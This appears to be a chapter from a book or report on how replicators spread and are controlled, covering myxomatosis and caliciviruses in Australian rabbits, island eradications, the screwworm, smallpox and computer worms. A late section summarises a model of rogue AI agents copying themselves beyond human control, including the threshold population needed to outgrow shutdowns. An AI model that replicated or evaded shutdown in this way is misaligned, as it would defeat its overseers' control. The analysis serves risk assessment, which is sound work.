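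The virus nearly failed in the field. Trials in the 1930s took place in dry country without mosquitoes, and the virus hardly spread. Between March and November 1950 researchers infected rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley, and again the virus seemed to die out. In December it reappeared and swept through southeastern Australia, where floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in normally dry country. Landholders probably helped by moving infected rabbits. By the following autumn the mosquitoes were less active and few susceptible rabbits remained in the affected areas, so the main epidemic ended. Some local populations had lost 99 to 100 percent of their rabbits. Observers guessed that tens of millions had died, but admitted they had little basis for the figure.

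The myxoma virus was the first check to reduce rabbit numbers over a large part of Australia, 91 years after Austin's shipment. It evolved in a related animal, the tapeti, and rabbits in Europe had never lived with it, so it wasn't a natural enemy that Australia's rabbits had left behind. A machine replicator would have no wild relatives whose diseases people could use against it.

### Fenner's measurements

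The Australian virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the virus's evolution by collecting samples from wild rabbits and injecting low doses into laboratory rabbits, usually five or six for each sample. Laboratory rabbits belong to the same species but had never been exposed to the disease, so any change in their death rate had to come from the virus. Five or six rabbits are too few to distinguish a virus that kills 99 percent from one that kills 95 percent, so the researchers also used survival time to sort the viruses into grades.

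| Virulence grade | Infected laboratory rabbits that die | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Less than 50% | Not determined |

The released virus belonged to grade 1. Within a few years grade 1 viruses had become fairly rare in the wild, and grade 3 viruses were the most common for the next thirty years. Most of these milder viruses still killed at least 70 percent of laboratory rabbits.

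To measure resistance, the researchers caught young wild rabbits that had not had the disease and infected them with a stored virus called KM13. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 percent over seven annual epidemics, or about seven generations of rabbits.

*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined 37 such trials from 1950 to 1995. The trials had used different viruses, so the paper put the virulence of each virus and the resistance of each group of rabbits on one scale, measured in standard deviations. If the two values are equal, half of the rabbits die. KM13 has a virulence of 1.2 and the original virus 3.4. In 1961 the original virus killed 71 percent of rabbits from Ouyen, in Victoria, which gives those rabbits a resistance of 2.85. KM13 kills 88 percent of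 rabbits with no inherited resistance, but on this scale it would have killed only about 5 percent of those from Ouyen.

Resistance rose quickly for ten years, then barely changed for at least another ten. Cooke and colleagues suggest that food shortages caused the pause. In the late 1960s, a fifth of the young rabbits at Lake Urana caught myxomatosis and recovered but died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger, so they could not pass on their resistance. Resistance rose again after scientists began introducing European rabbit fleas in 1968 to help spread the virus. The later trials used deadlier viruses, which might have distorted the trend, but rabbit numbers recovered at roughly the times the resistance estimates imply.

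### Why intermediate virulence spread best

A virus that kills quickly has less time to reach another host. Suppose a rabbit begins to infect mosquitoes a week after it catches the virus. A grade 1 virus would then have about six days to spread before the rabbit died, and a grade 3A virus would have 10 to 15 days. If mosquitoes bite at a constant rate, the milder virus has roughly twice as many chances to spread, and so about twice the reproduction number, R.

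But a very mild virus also spreads poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon clears it from the skin. Mosquitoes pick up the virus efficiently only when its concentration in the skin is high. In laboratory rabbits, grade 4 viruses stayed at high concentrations the longest and spread best. Similarly, in experiments with fleas and wild rabbits, the rabbits that infected the most fleas lived with the disease for several weeks and then died, while survivors infected relatively few.

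Grade 3 was nevertheless more common than grade 4 in wild rabbits, probably because they were becoming resistant. Resistant rabbits control the virus better, so grade 3 behaves in them much as grade 4 does in laboratory rabbits. In mathematical models too, grade 4 does best in rabbits without resistance and grade 3B in more resistant ones.

A separate release of the virus in Europe had a similar outcome. In June 1952 the owner of an estate in northern France infected two rabbits with a different strain to clear his land. The virus spread across western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it, and Britain lost an estimated 99 percent of its wild rabbits. As in Australia, milder viruses became common and rabbits became resistant, although at different speeds.

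In 2019, Joel Alves, Francis Jiggins and colleagues looked for the genetic basis of resistance by comparing modern rabbits with museum specimens from before the epidemics. They found that the same gene variants, many of them in genes involved in immunity, had become more common in Australia, France and Britain. These variants already existed before the virus arrived, so resistance could evolve without new mutations. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* finds that the virus, by contrast, evolved along different genetic paths in Britain and Australia.

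### A deadlier virus again

The virus did not keep getting milder. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes samples from the 1990s that made the immune systems of laboratory rabbits collapse, without the usual signs of myxomatosis. Some killed faster than the virus released in 1950. The researchers interpret this as an adaptation to resistant rabbits, since a virus that suppresses the immune system more strongly can persist in a host that would otherwise clear it. But laboratory rabbits have no inherited resistance, so the tests don't show that wild rabbits were dying at the same rate.

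Despite the rabbits' resistance, myxomatosis had a lasting effect. By one estimate that Kerr and colleagues cite, rabbit numbers in the early 1990s were perhaps 5 percent of their former level in farming districts and 25 percent in the drier rangelands. The virus was not the only cause of the decline, since fleas had helped to spread it and farmers had destroyed many warrens.

### The caliciviruses

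The next virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV), is a calicivirus that usually kills adult rabbits within a few days. Scientists were still testing it in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, when it escaped to the mainland in October 1995, probably carried by flies. It killed up to 95 percent of the rabbits in some dry areas but was less effective in cooler, wetter ones, partly because a harmless related virus there gave rabbits some protection. Several small desert mammals later spread back into large areas, probably because with fewer rabbits there were more plants to eat and fewer foxes and cats.

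Rabbits began to evolve resistance to RHDV too, but Peter Elsworth and colleagues reported in 2014 that the virus had become more virulent. One likely reason is that flies can pick up RHDV from carcasses, so it can go on spreading after its host dies. Diseases do not always become less deadly with time, and myxoma virus became milder because it spread mainly from living rabbits.

A new type, RHDV2, reached Australia by accident around 2014. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* (2025) notes that it closely resembled a strain from Portugal and may have travelled on an air passenger's clothes or shoes. It can kill very young rabbits and some that are immune to the older virus. David Ramsey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it had reduced rabbit numbers by about 60 percent on average at the sites they monitored.

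### Rabbits today and the search for new controls

Australia has about 200 million rabbits, and their numbers are booming after several good breeding years (Smith 2026, *Feral rabbit numbers are booming, so do myxomatosis and calicivirus still work*). *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* reports that rabbits cost farmers more than A$200 million a year and affect 322 threatened species. CSIRO, the national science agency, expects each rabbit virus to lose effectiveness after about 10 to 15 years, so RHDV2 is due to weaken about now. Good weather and a weakening virus would both increase rabbit numbers, so the boom alone doesn't show that the virus has stopped working.

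Researchers therefore want a new control ready every 10 to 15 years. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol* announced A$2.6 million towards the A$4 million first phase of a new programme, which will look for new variants of RHDV. That phase costs about as much as farmers lose to rabbits in a week. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Strengthening the viral rabbit biocontrol pipeline for sustainable long-term rabbit control* (2025) reports the first reliable way to grow RHDV in cell cultures, which should help the programme. The same project sequenced the genomes of more than 300 rabbits to find targets for genetic control, which could, for example, spread infertility through the population.

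A stronger virus could also harm native rabbits and hares on other continents, and nobody could recall it once it spread there. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* argues against engineering RHDV2 to be more effective, because RHDV2 reached Australia and New Zealand independently and seems almost impossible to confine.

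## Eradication campaigns and when they succeed

Eradication removes every individual of a species from a defined area, while control only holds its numbers down. Spraying locusts and releasing viruses against Australia's rabbits are forms of control, so people have to keep doing them. Eradication can permanently end the damage and most of the expense, but if a few animals survive, nearly all the money spent may be wasted.

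### The conditions for success

In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, an analysis from the 1990s, the Australian government scientists Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien listed three conditions without which eradication fails:

- People remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density.
- No animals enter from outside.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk from the methods used.

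For eradication to be a better choice than control, people must also be able to detect the animals at low densities, the benefits must justify the cost, and the public and the law must support the campaign. Other ecologists stress that funding must last until the campaign ends and that one agency needs legal power to act on everyone's land. A campaign in British Columbia against the codling moth, an apple pest, lacked such an agency, and its managers eventually settled for control.

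The first condition is hard to meet because the survivors of a cull often breed faster, as Australia's rabbits did. Bomford and O'Brien cite culled populations of feral goats that grew by 75 percent a year. At that rate, hunters have to kill 43 percent of the goats every year just to keep their number constant. Survivors also learn to avoid hunters and dogs, as goats did during the 12-year eradication on Raoul Island, New Zealand. Those goats doubled their birth rate as the vegetation recovered.

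The third condition fails if some animals refuse poisoned bait and pass their wariness on to their young, since more of the same bait won't kill them. Combining methods helps, as on New Zealand's Kapiti Island, where people removed the possums with traps, poison and trained dogs.

Bomford and O'Brien thought it highly unlikely that Australia could eradicate any widespread pest with the methods of the time. Nobody had yet eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent.

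### Why the last few cost the most

Suppose an island has 1,000 goats, and a hunter has a 1 percent chance per day of finding and killing any particular goat. The hunter kills about ten goats on the first day, but once only one goat is left, killing it takes 100 days on average. These figures leave out births.

| Stage | Goats killed | Hunter-days | Hunter-days per goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 100 | 900 | 230 | 0.3 |
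| From 100 to 10 | 90 | 226 | 2.5 |
| From 10 to 0 | 10 | 293 | 29 |

The last ten goats take more work to remove than the first 900, and the real figures for Raoul Island were worse. Bomford and O'Brien report that removing the last goat there took 1,000 hunter-days, and that the last five cost $10,000 each.

Hunters also don't know when they have killed the last goat. In this example, they would have to search for about 300 more days to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single survivor, if there was one. If they stopped early and missed one breeding pair, growth of 75 percent a year would bring the population back to 1,000 in about 11 years.

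In 2011, helicopters dropped poison on Henderson Island in the South Pacific to kill tens of thousands of Pacific rats. Geneticists later estimated that only a few dozen had survived, but within a few years the island was full of rats again.

Searching a whole island for a few rats is so expensive that managers often don't try. According to Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*, they normally wait until any survivors have multiplied enough to be obvious, then repeat the operation. Waiting is reasonable if the rats can't leave the island, but it would be reckless with a replicator that could spread elsewhere in the meantime.

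### The Allee effect

Managers can sometimes stop before the last individual. When the Allee effect (named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee) is strong, populations below a threshold die out, often because animals have trouble finding mates. One way to add this to the logistic equation is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

where A is the threshold. When N is below A, the last term is negative and the population declines. If the goats in the example had a threshold of 50, hunters could stop after about 300 days instead of 750.

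The spongy moth, a European insect that strips trees in North America, has such a threshold. Females attract males by scent, and in a sparse population many females never mate. In 2003, Andrew Liebhold and Jordi Bascompte fitted a model to records of isolated moth populations. They found that killing just over 80 percent of the moths would usually eradicate a population if traps had caught fewer than 100 males. Many new populations die out without treatment. In British Columbia, traps caught the moths at 120 sites between 1978 and 1998, but the authorities carried out only 20 eradication programmes.

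However, managers rarely know the threshold in advance, and Bomford and O'Brien warn that a single fertile pair is sometimes enough for recovery. Thomas Austin's two dozen rabbits were enough to populate most of Australia. A network of factories might have a threshold if destroying its only plant for one essential part stopped the rest from copying themselves, but a machine that could make all its own parts would not have this weakness.

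### The record on islands

Islands are the best places for eradication because the sea keeps new animals out. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* counts at least 1,300 attempts on islands worldwide by 2014. The first success was apparently the removal of goats from Norfolk Island, east of Australia, in 1857. A 2022 review by Dena Spatz and colleagues found that 88 percent of 1,550 attempts on 998 islands succeeded. But managers mostly choose islands where they expect to succeed, and some failures probably go unreported, so the chance of success on a typical island is lower.

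Success also varies with the species and the location. In 2007 Jamie MacKay and colleagues counted 17 failures in 45 attempts to eradicate house mice, whereas fewer than one in ten campaigns against rats had failed. Mice have small home ranges, so even a small gap in the bait can leave some mice with none within reach. Rat campaigns fail about twice as often on tropical islands as elsewhere, because rats there have natural food all year and land crabs eat the bait.

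Eradication was once impractical on large islands, but helicopters and satellite navigation have made it possible. Managers cleared rats from Langara Island in Canada (31 square kilometres) in 1995 and from New Zealand's Campbell Island (113 square kilometres) in 2001. Goats are easier to find because they seek company. In the Galápagos, hunters released goats with radio collars, followed them to the remaining herds and shot the goats without collars. By 2006 they had removed the goats from northern Isabela (about 2,500 square kilometres).

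**Macquarie Island**, an Australian reserve of 128 square kilometres, lies about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica. Sealers brought rabbits there in the 1870s, and ships brought rats and mice. Rangers released myxoma virus in 1978, and rabbit numbers fell sharply, but they rose again as the virus became less effective. By the mid-2000s there were more than 100,000 rabbits, and they were stripping whole hillsides of vegetation. Rangers had killed the island's last cats in 2000, and ecologists disagree about how much this helped the rabbits.

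The first attempt to drop poison, in 2010, covered less than a tenth of the island before bad weather stopped it. In early 2011 the team released rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which killed most of the rabbits, and that winter helicopters spread bait over the whole island twice. Hunters with dogs then found only 13 rabbits, the last in November 2011. They kept searching until 2014 and found no more. The campaign cost about A$25 million, and the poison killed at least 2,400 native birds. The team killed the rabbits that survived the virus before resistance could spread, as it had on the Australian mainland.

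Sealing and whaling ships brought Norway rats to South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, where the rats ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Rats could live on only about 1,000 of the island's 3,500 square kilometres, and glaciers that they couldn't cross divided this land into areas. The South Georgia Heritage Trust, a Scottish charity, could therefore clear one area at a time without rats returning from the next. The glaciers were retreating, so a later campaign might have had to treat all the areas at once. The Trust dropped bait from helicopters in 2011, 2013 and 2015. In 2017 and 2018 searchers used trained dogs and thousands of detection devices, such as sticks that rats chew. They found no sign of rodents, and the Trust declared success in May 2018. The campaign cost about £10 million.

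These eradications are strong evidence that the methods work, because the rodents had lived on both islands for over a century and disappeared when the poison was dropped.

### How sterile males stop the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow. A female lays up to 3,000 eggs in her life, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* (2026), but she mates only once. The American entomologist Edward Knipling realised in the 1930s that if she mated with a sterile male, none of her eggs would hatch. Factories now raise huge numbers of the flies and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft release them.

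Suppose an area has a million wild males and a million wild females, and the population grows fivefold per generation if nothing stops it. If aircraft release S sterile males in every generation, and these compete equally well for mates, N wild males leave

5N × N/(N + S)

wild males in the next generation. The table compares two sizes of release with an insecticide that kills 90 percent of each generation.

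| Generation | Insecticide kills 90% | 9 million sterile males | 3 million sterile males |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 50 | 9,390,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 0 | |

The insecticide halves the population each time. As the wild population shrinks, hunting becomes less productive, but sterile males become more effective because they make up a larger share of the males. Releasing sterile males in effect creates a strong Allee effect, in which the wild population declines if it is smaller than a quarter of the number released. Above that threshold it keeps growing, so too small a release fails completely. Factory-raised males often compete poorly with wild ones, so real campaigns need to release more of them than this.

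### The push south to Panama

In 1954 the method eradicated the screwworm from the Caribbean island of Curaçao within a few months. Florida and the rest of the southeastern United States were free of it by 1959. The US government announced national eradication in 1966, but flies kept arriving from Mexico. US cases rose about 200-fold in a year, from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL.

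The United States and its neighbours therefore extended the campaign south. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991 and Panama by 2006. The campaign stopped at the Darién Gap, a forest on the narrow strip of land where Panama meets Colombia. The fly had been eradicated north of the Gap but still lived in much of South America, so aircraft had to keep releasing sterile flies over the Gap indefinitely to stop it from returning.

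The barrier failed in 2023. Likely causes include illegal cattle movements and weaker inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their relative importance is unclear. The fly then spread through every Central American country and Mexico. By October 2026 these countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026).

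### The screwworm in late 2026

The United States confirmed its first screwworm case of the current outbreak on 3 June 2026, in Texas. It recorded 30 cases in June, 14 in July and four in August, and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, credited the decline to the efforts of governments and ranchers. Cases then surged, and the Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026) reports 139 by mid-November in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports that November's total passed 100, three times October's. Tripling in a month means a doubling time of about 19 days.

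Peng and Rosenthal (2026), in *Deadly Screwworm Spreads Fast With Milder Weather Fueling Resurgence*, attribute much of the autumn increase to milder temperatures and humidity. The weather may therefore have caused part of the summer lull. Case counts also miss infected wildlife and unreported cases in livestock.

The main constraint is the supply of sterile flies. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage is hampering the response. KSL says the United States released 500 million a week in the 1960s and 1970s, but the plants closed after the campaign succeeded. Rollins said in June that 400 to 500 million a week would be needed, while the only plant then working, in Panama, made 100 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico that month.

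A third sterile fly plant is due to open in Texas in spring 2027. Charles gives its capacity as 300 million flies a week, but *US farm agency says Texas sterile fly facility to open* (Douglas, 2026) reports a planned output of 100 million by the end of 2027 and up to 300 million by the end of 2028. At a doubling time of 19 days, wild flies could multiply tenfold in about two months, although winter cold should slow them. Mexico still has more than 1,500 active cases, so flies could keep crossing the border even if Texas eliminated its own flies.

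### Why smallpox could be eradicated

Smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people who caught its main form. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million.

The smallpox virus met Bomford and O'Brien's conditions unusually well. It infected only humans, so it could not return from animals. Survivors were immune, usually for life, and did not carry the virus. A single dose of vaccine gave years of protection, and freeze-dried vaccine kept for weeks in tropical heat. Nearly everyone infected developed a recognisable rash, and few people spread the virus before they felt ill.

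These features made it possible to stop the virus without vaccinating everyone. In Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This method, called ring vaccination, worked partly because smallpox took about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, and the vaccine could still protect someone a few days after exposure. Other countries adopted it, including India, where mass vaccination alone had failed to end transmission.

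Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox, although it also has a good vaccine and no animal host. Fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. Besides smallpox, people have eradicated only one viral disease worldwide, the cattle disease rinderpest, in 2011.

### Catching an invader early

The northern giant hornet, an Asian insect that can destroy a honeybee colony within hours, appeared in Washington State in December 2019. In October 2020, entomologists attached a radio tag to a captured hornet and followed it to a nest in a tree. The nest held nearly 200 new queens, each of which could have tried to start a nest the next spring. The entomologists destroyed that nest, and three more in 2021. Members of the public supplied about half of the confirmed sightings. The authorities found no hornets in the next three years and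 declared the species eradicated from the United States in December 2024. Many small introductions fail without intervention, so the campaign may not have prevented an invasion, but destroying the queens greatly reduced the risk.

The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* is a better comparison, because one government acted early against it and others did not. In 1984 a biologist found about a square metre of an aquarium strain off Monaco. Scientists called for eradication in 1991, when the seaweed still covered a limited area, but nobody carried it out. By 2000 it had spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean. The same strain turned up in a lagoon near San Diego in June 2000. Within weeks, divers began covering the patches with plastic sheets and injecting chlorine underneath. California declared it eradicated in 2006, after spending more than $7 million. After two decades of spread,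 the Mediterranean population also declined in many places, for reasons that are still unclear.

Eradication is much less likely to succeed when an infestation covers a large area. In 2002, Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn compared efforts to eradicate weeds in California. Professionals usually succeeded against infestations smaller than one hectare, but eliminated only about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn judged success above 1,000 hectares very unlikely with realistic resources, because the work required rose so steeply with area.

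Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested which factors were linked to success in 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Local campaigns succeeded more often than regional or national ones, but reaction time made no significant difference. A fast reaction may matter mainly because it keeps the area small. A slow-spreading plant can still be local after ten years, while a fast-spreading insect may cross a region in one year. The time available to stop a machine replicator would likewise depend on how fast it spread, and people might not notice it if it looked like ordinary industrial equipment.

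Invasive species are usually detected early only when someone is looking for them. In 1999 a regular survey of Australian ports found the black-striped mussel in a marina in Darwin, where it had arrived less than six months earlier. This Caribbean species can cover surfaces in layers 15 centimetres thick. Within nine days of the discovery, the authorities had closed the marina and treated it with 160 tonnes of bleach and 54 tonnes of copper sulphate. The treatment eradicated the mussel and killed everything else living in the marina.

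## Self-copying programs, from computer worms to AI agents

A computer worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from one computer to another over a network, without human help. Worms are replicators that people designed, and several have spread around the world. They take over existing computers, whereas a machine replicator would build new hardware. A worm's carrying capacity is therefore roughly the number of computers with the weakness it exploits.

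Many worms contact internet addresses more or less at random. At first, almost every vulnerable computer that a copy reaches is uninfected, so the number of infected computers grows exponentially. Later, more of the contacts reach computers that already have the worm, and growth slows. The total follows a logistic curve, as in the SIR model without recovery.

### Code Red

Code Red infected computers running Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Researchers in San Diego tracked it by recording traffic to a large block of unused internet addresses, which people rarely have a reason to contact. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July. An earlier version had spread slowly for a week because every copy contacted the same addresses in the same order. As with Australia's domestic rabbits, its slow spread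 was a poor predictor of how its successor would spread.

The number of infected machines grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, and new infections peaked at about 2,000 a minute. The researchers compared their data with a logistic curve that has a growth rate r of 1.6 per hour and a ceiling of 360,000 machines. This r gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. The researchers later published a doubling time of 37 minutes, but that seems to be 1/r, the time in which a population grows 2.7-fold.

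On the logistic curve, growth is almost over by 20:00, but the worm was still infecting new machines at midnight. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to owners repairing or disconnecting their machines during the day. Zou, Gong and Towsley, in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, add that the worm's traffic congested the network and slowed its spread.

The copies stopped spreading at midnight UTC because the worm's author had programmed them to stop then. By that time they had infected most of the vulnerable machines. The worm became active again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines that day. The number was probably lower than before because some owners had installed Microsoft's patch, which removed the weakness.

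Microsoft had released the patch 23 days before the July outbreak, so people had time to install it before the peak. Some owners and network operators responded on the day of the outbreak, but too few to prevent the peak. Even after heavy news coverage, only about a third of the infected machines had the patch by the end of July. The share rose to 64 percent after the August outbreak began. Code Red and its later strains cost an estimated $2.6 billion.

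### Slammer and the shortage of bandwidth

Slammer, which infected Microsoft database software, spread far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. They give its early doubling time as 8.5 seconds, based on an estimate that each copy infected seven machines a minute, but the formula 0.693/r gives about six seconds at that rate.

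Slammer's growth followed the logistic curve closely at first, but the worm's total traffic levelled off abruptly after about three minutes. The limiting resource was bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Each copy sent data as fast as its connection allowed, so the copies were soon competing for bandwidth. Early on, a copy contacted about 4,000 addresses a second on average. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million contacts a second, but the total levelled off at about 55 million.

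The shortage of bandwidth slowed the worm but saved few machines. If Slammer had started from one copy and kept following the logistic curve, it would have infected 90 percent of 75,000 machines in two to three minutes. Because bandwidth is a flow, like sunlight, the copies could keep contacting machines at a steady total rate until they had reached nearly every vulnerable one.

Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic took up bandwidth that other people needed, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, adds that terminals for entering emergency calls failed in Bellevue, Washington.

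Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise. This freed up bandwidth but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Early on, the number of infected machines had doubled in under nine seconds. The researchers concluded that only automatic defences could be fast enough.

The patch for this weakness had been available for six months. If half the owners of the infected machines had installed it, each copy would have found new machines half as often, but infections would still have doubled every 17 seconds. Stopping the outbreak would have required almost everyone to install the patch. A copy that infects seven machines a minute for an hour has an R0 of 420, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 99.8 percent.

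### Conficker, which lasted for years

Conficker began to spread on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the weakness it exploited. CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* shows activity rising in an S-shaped curve on the first day, to a maximum of about 115,000 active addresses an hour by early evening. That peak was a poor guide to how far the worm could spread, because a new version that appeared at the end of December could also spread through USB drives and shared folders. SRI International later estimated that the first version was active on fewer than one million machines and the second on fewer than three million.

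Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the Conficker worm in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a median of 37 percent a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

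The main human response came in early 2009, almost two years before the peak, when an alliance of companies and researchers blocked most of the internet addresses through which the worm's creators could send instructions to infected machines. The worm kept spreading because its copies did not need new instructions to do so. The blocking probably prevented much greater damage, although the creators regained access to some machines and sold fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. According to a review described by SecurityWeek, the alliance's greatest failure was not getting the infected machines cleaned, though full success might have been unrealistic.

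Several countries set up national centres to help owners clean infected computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries, although there were so few of them that the study could have missed a small effect. Levels of unlicensed software use and technological development explained most of the variation between countries in how common the worm became. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, so their machines stay vulnerable. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so it survived mainly on computers whose owners were unusually slow to upgrade.

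A patch was available before each of the three worms began to spread, but these cases can't show how often patching works. When enough owners install a patch in time, no large outbreak follows for researchers to measure.

### A model of AI-agent populations

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers what would happen if agents outside human control took over computers and used them to run more agents. The paper cites research reporting that AI agents have copied themselves in tests.

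Each member of the population is a running AI system that can help to add others. A copied file doesn't count until it runs and can contribute. If the agents work independently, their number N changes at the rate

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here τ is the average length of an attempt to add agents, and q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears during each interval τ, for example because people shut the agents down.

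The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the population halves about every seven intervals. If the chance is 30 percent, the population doubles in the same time. The number of agents doesn't affect whether the population grows, because it multiplies gains and losses equally. The copies of a worm also work independently, so a single copy can start an outbreak.

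Cooperating agents make one joint attempt in each interval, and a success adds κ agents for every agent in the population. The chance of success is now p(N), which rises with the number of agents:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

N₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested, and p₀ is that group's chance of success. The number β measures how much extra agents help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting gains equal to losses gives the critical population size:

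N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

The population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, which is a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents has a 10 percent chance of success, μ/κ is 0.2 and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463. The table shows the growth rates with κ again set to 1.

| Agents | Chance of success | Per-capita growth rate (per interval) |
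|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 100 | 16% | −0.04 |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 0.19 |

A company that tested 16 of these agents would see the population shrink, but 500 would multiply. Growth also speeds up as the population gets larger, whereas logistic growth slows down. The doubling time falls from about 33 intervals at 1,000 agents to 8.5 at 10,000.

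The critical size depends strongly on the loss rate. If people shut down 40 percent of the agents in each interval instead of 20 percent, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1.7 million. As with the spongy moth, people could also stop before removing every agent. But more capable agents would lower the critical size, to about 90 if the group of 16 had a 15 percent chance of success.

Nobody knows whether real agents have such a threshold, or where it would be. The best data come from a software security test with groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka used it to estimate β at between 0.025 and 0.069. With the other values in the example unchanged, the critical size could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,800. The test also measured performance on a task other than adding agents, and many other curves would fit results from only three group sizes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents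 at once on a mathematical problem, far more than in any published security test. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change.

### Checks missing from the model

Above the critical size, the modelled population grows forever, because the equations leave out most of the checks that stop real populations. They assume no scarcity, so the agents never run short of computers. But real worms ran out of vulnerable machines, and Slammer also ran short of bandwidth. AI agents could reach such limits much sooner, because a large AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs powerful hardware to run, while a copy of Slammer took up only 404 bytes on the network.

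The model also assumes that a success benefits every agent, so a population ten times as large gains ten times as many new members. If each success added at most 100 agents regardless of the population's size, a population that lost 20 percent of its members per interval could not stay above 500, because above that size it would lose more than 100 agents per interval and gain at most 100.

The model assumes a constant loss rate, so the same fraction of agents disappears at any population size. If large populations are easier to notice, people may shut down a larger fraction of their agents, which would slow growth. But if people can shut down only a fixed number a day, that fraction falls as the population grows, just as predators that are already full eat a smaller fraction of a larger prey population. The model also leaves out software patches, which could make computers resistant after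 the first attacks.

In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka add one form of crowding, in which too many agents get in each other's way. In their example, the population then grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents, and shrinks above that range. The upper limit would disappear if the agents could avoid crowding by splitting into separate groups.

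## Mirror bacteria, a designed replicator with few natural enemies

A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical microbe built entirely from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. If somebody made one, it would have an extreme form of the enemy release that helped rabbits in Australia, because the viruses, predators and immune systems that kill natural bacteria would probably work poorly against it. But it might also struggle to find food, and in 2026 researchers publicly disagreed about which effect would matter more.

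### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property that chemists call chirality. Life uses mostly one form of each. The sugars in DNA are right-handed, and cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids. Enzymes and receptors work by fitting closely around other molecules, so they usually bind only one form, much as a left glove doesn't fit the right hand. Some smaller molecules, such as phosphate and ammonium, are identical to their mirror images, or achiral, so both ordinary and mirror-image life could use them.

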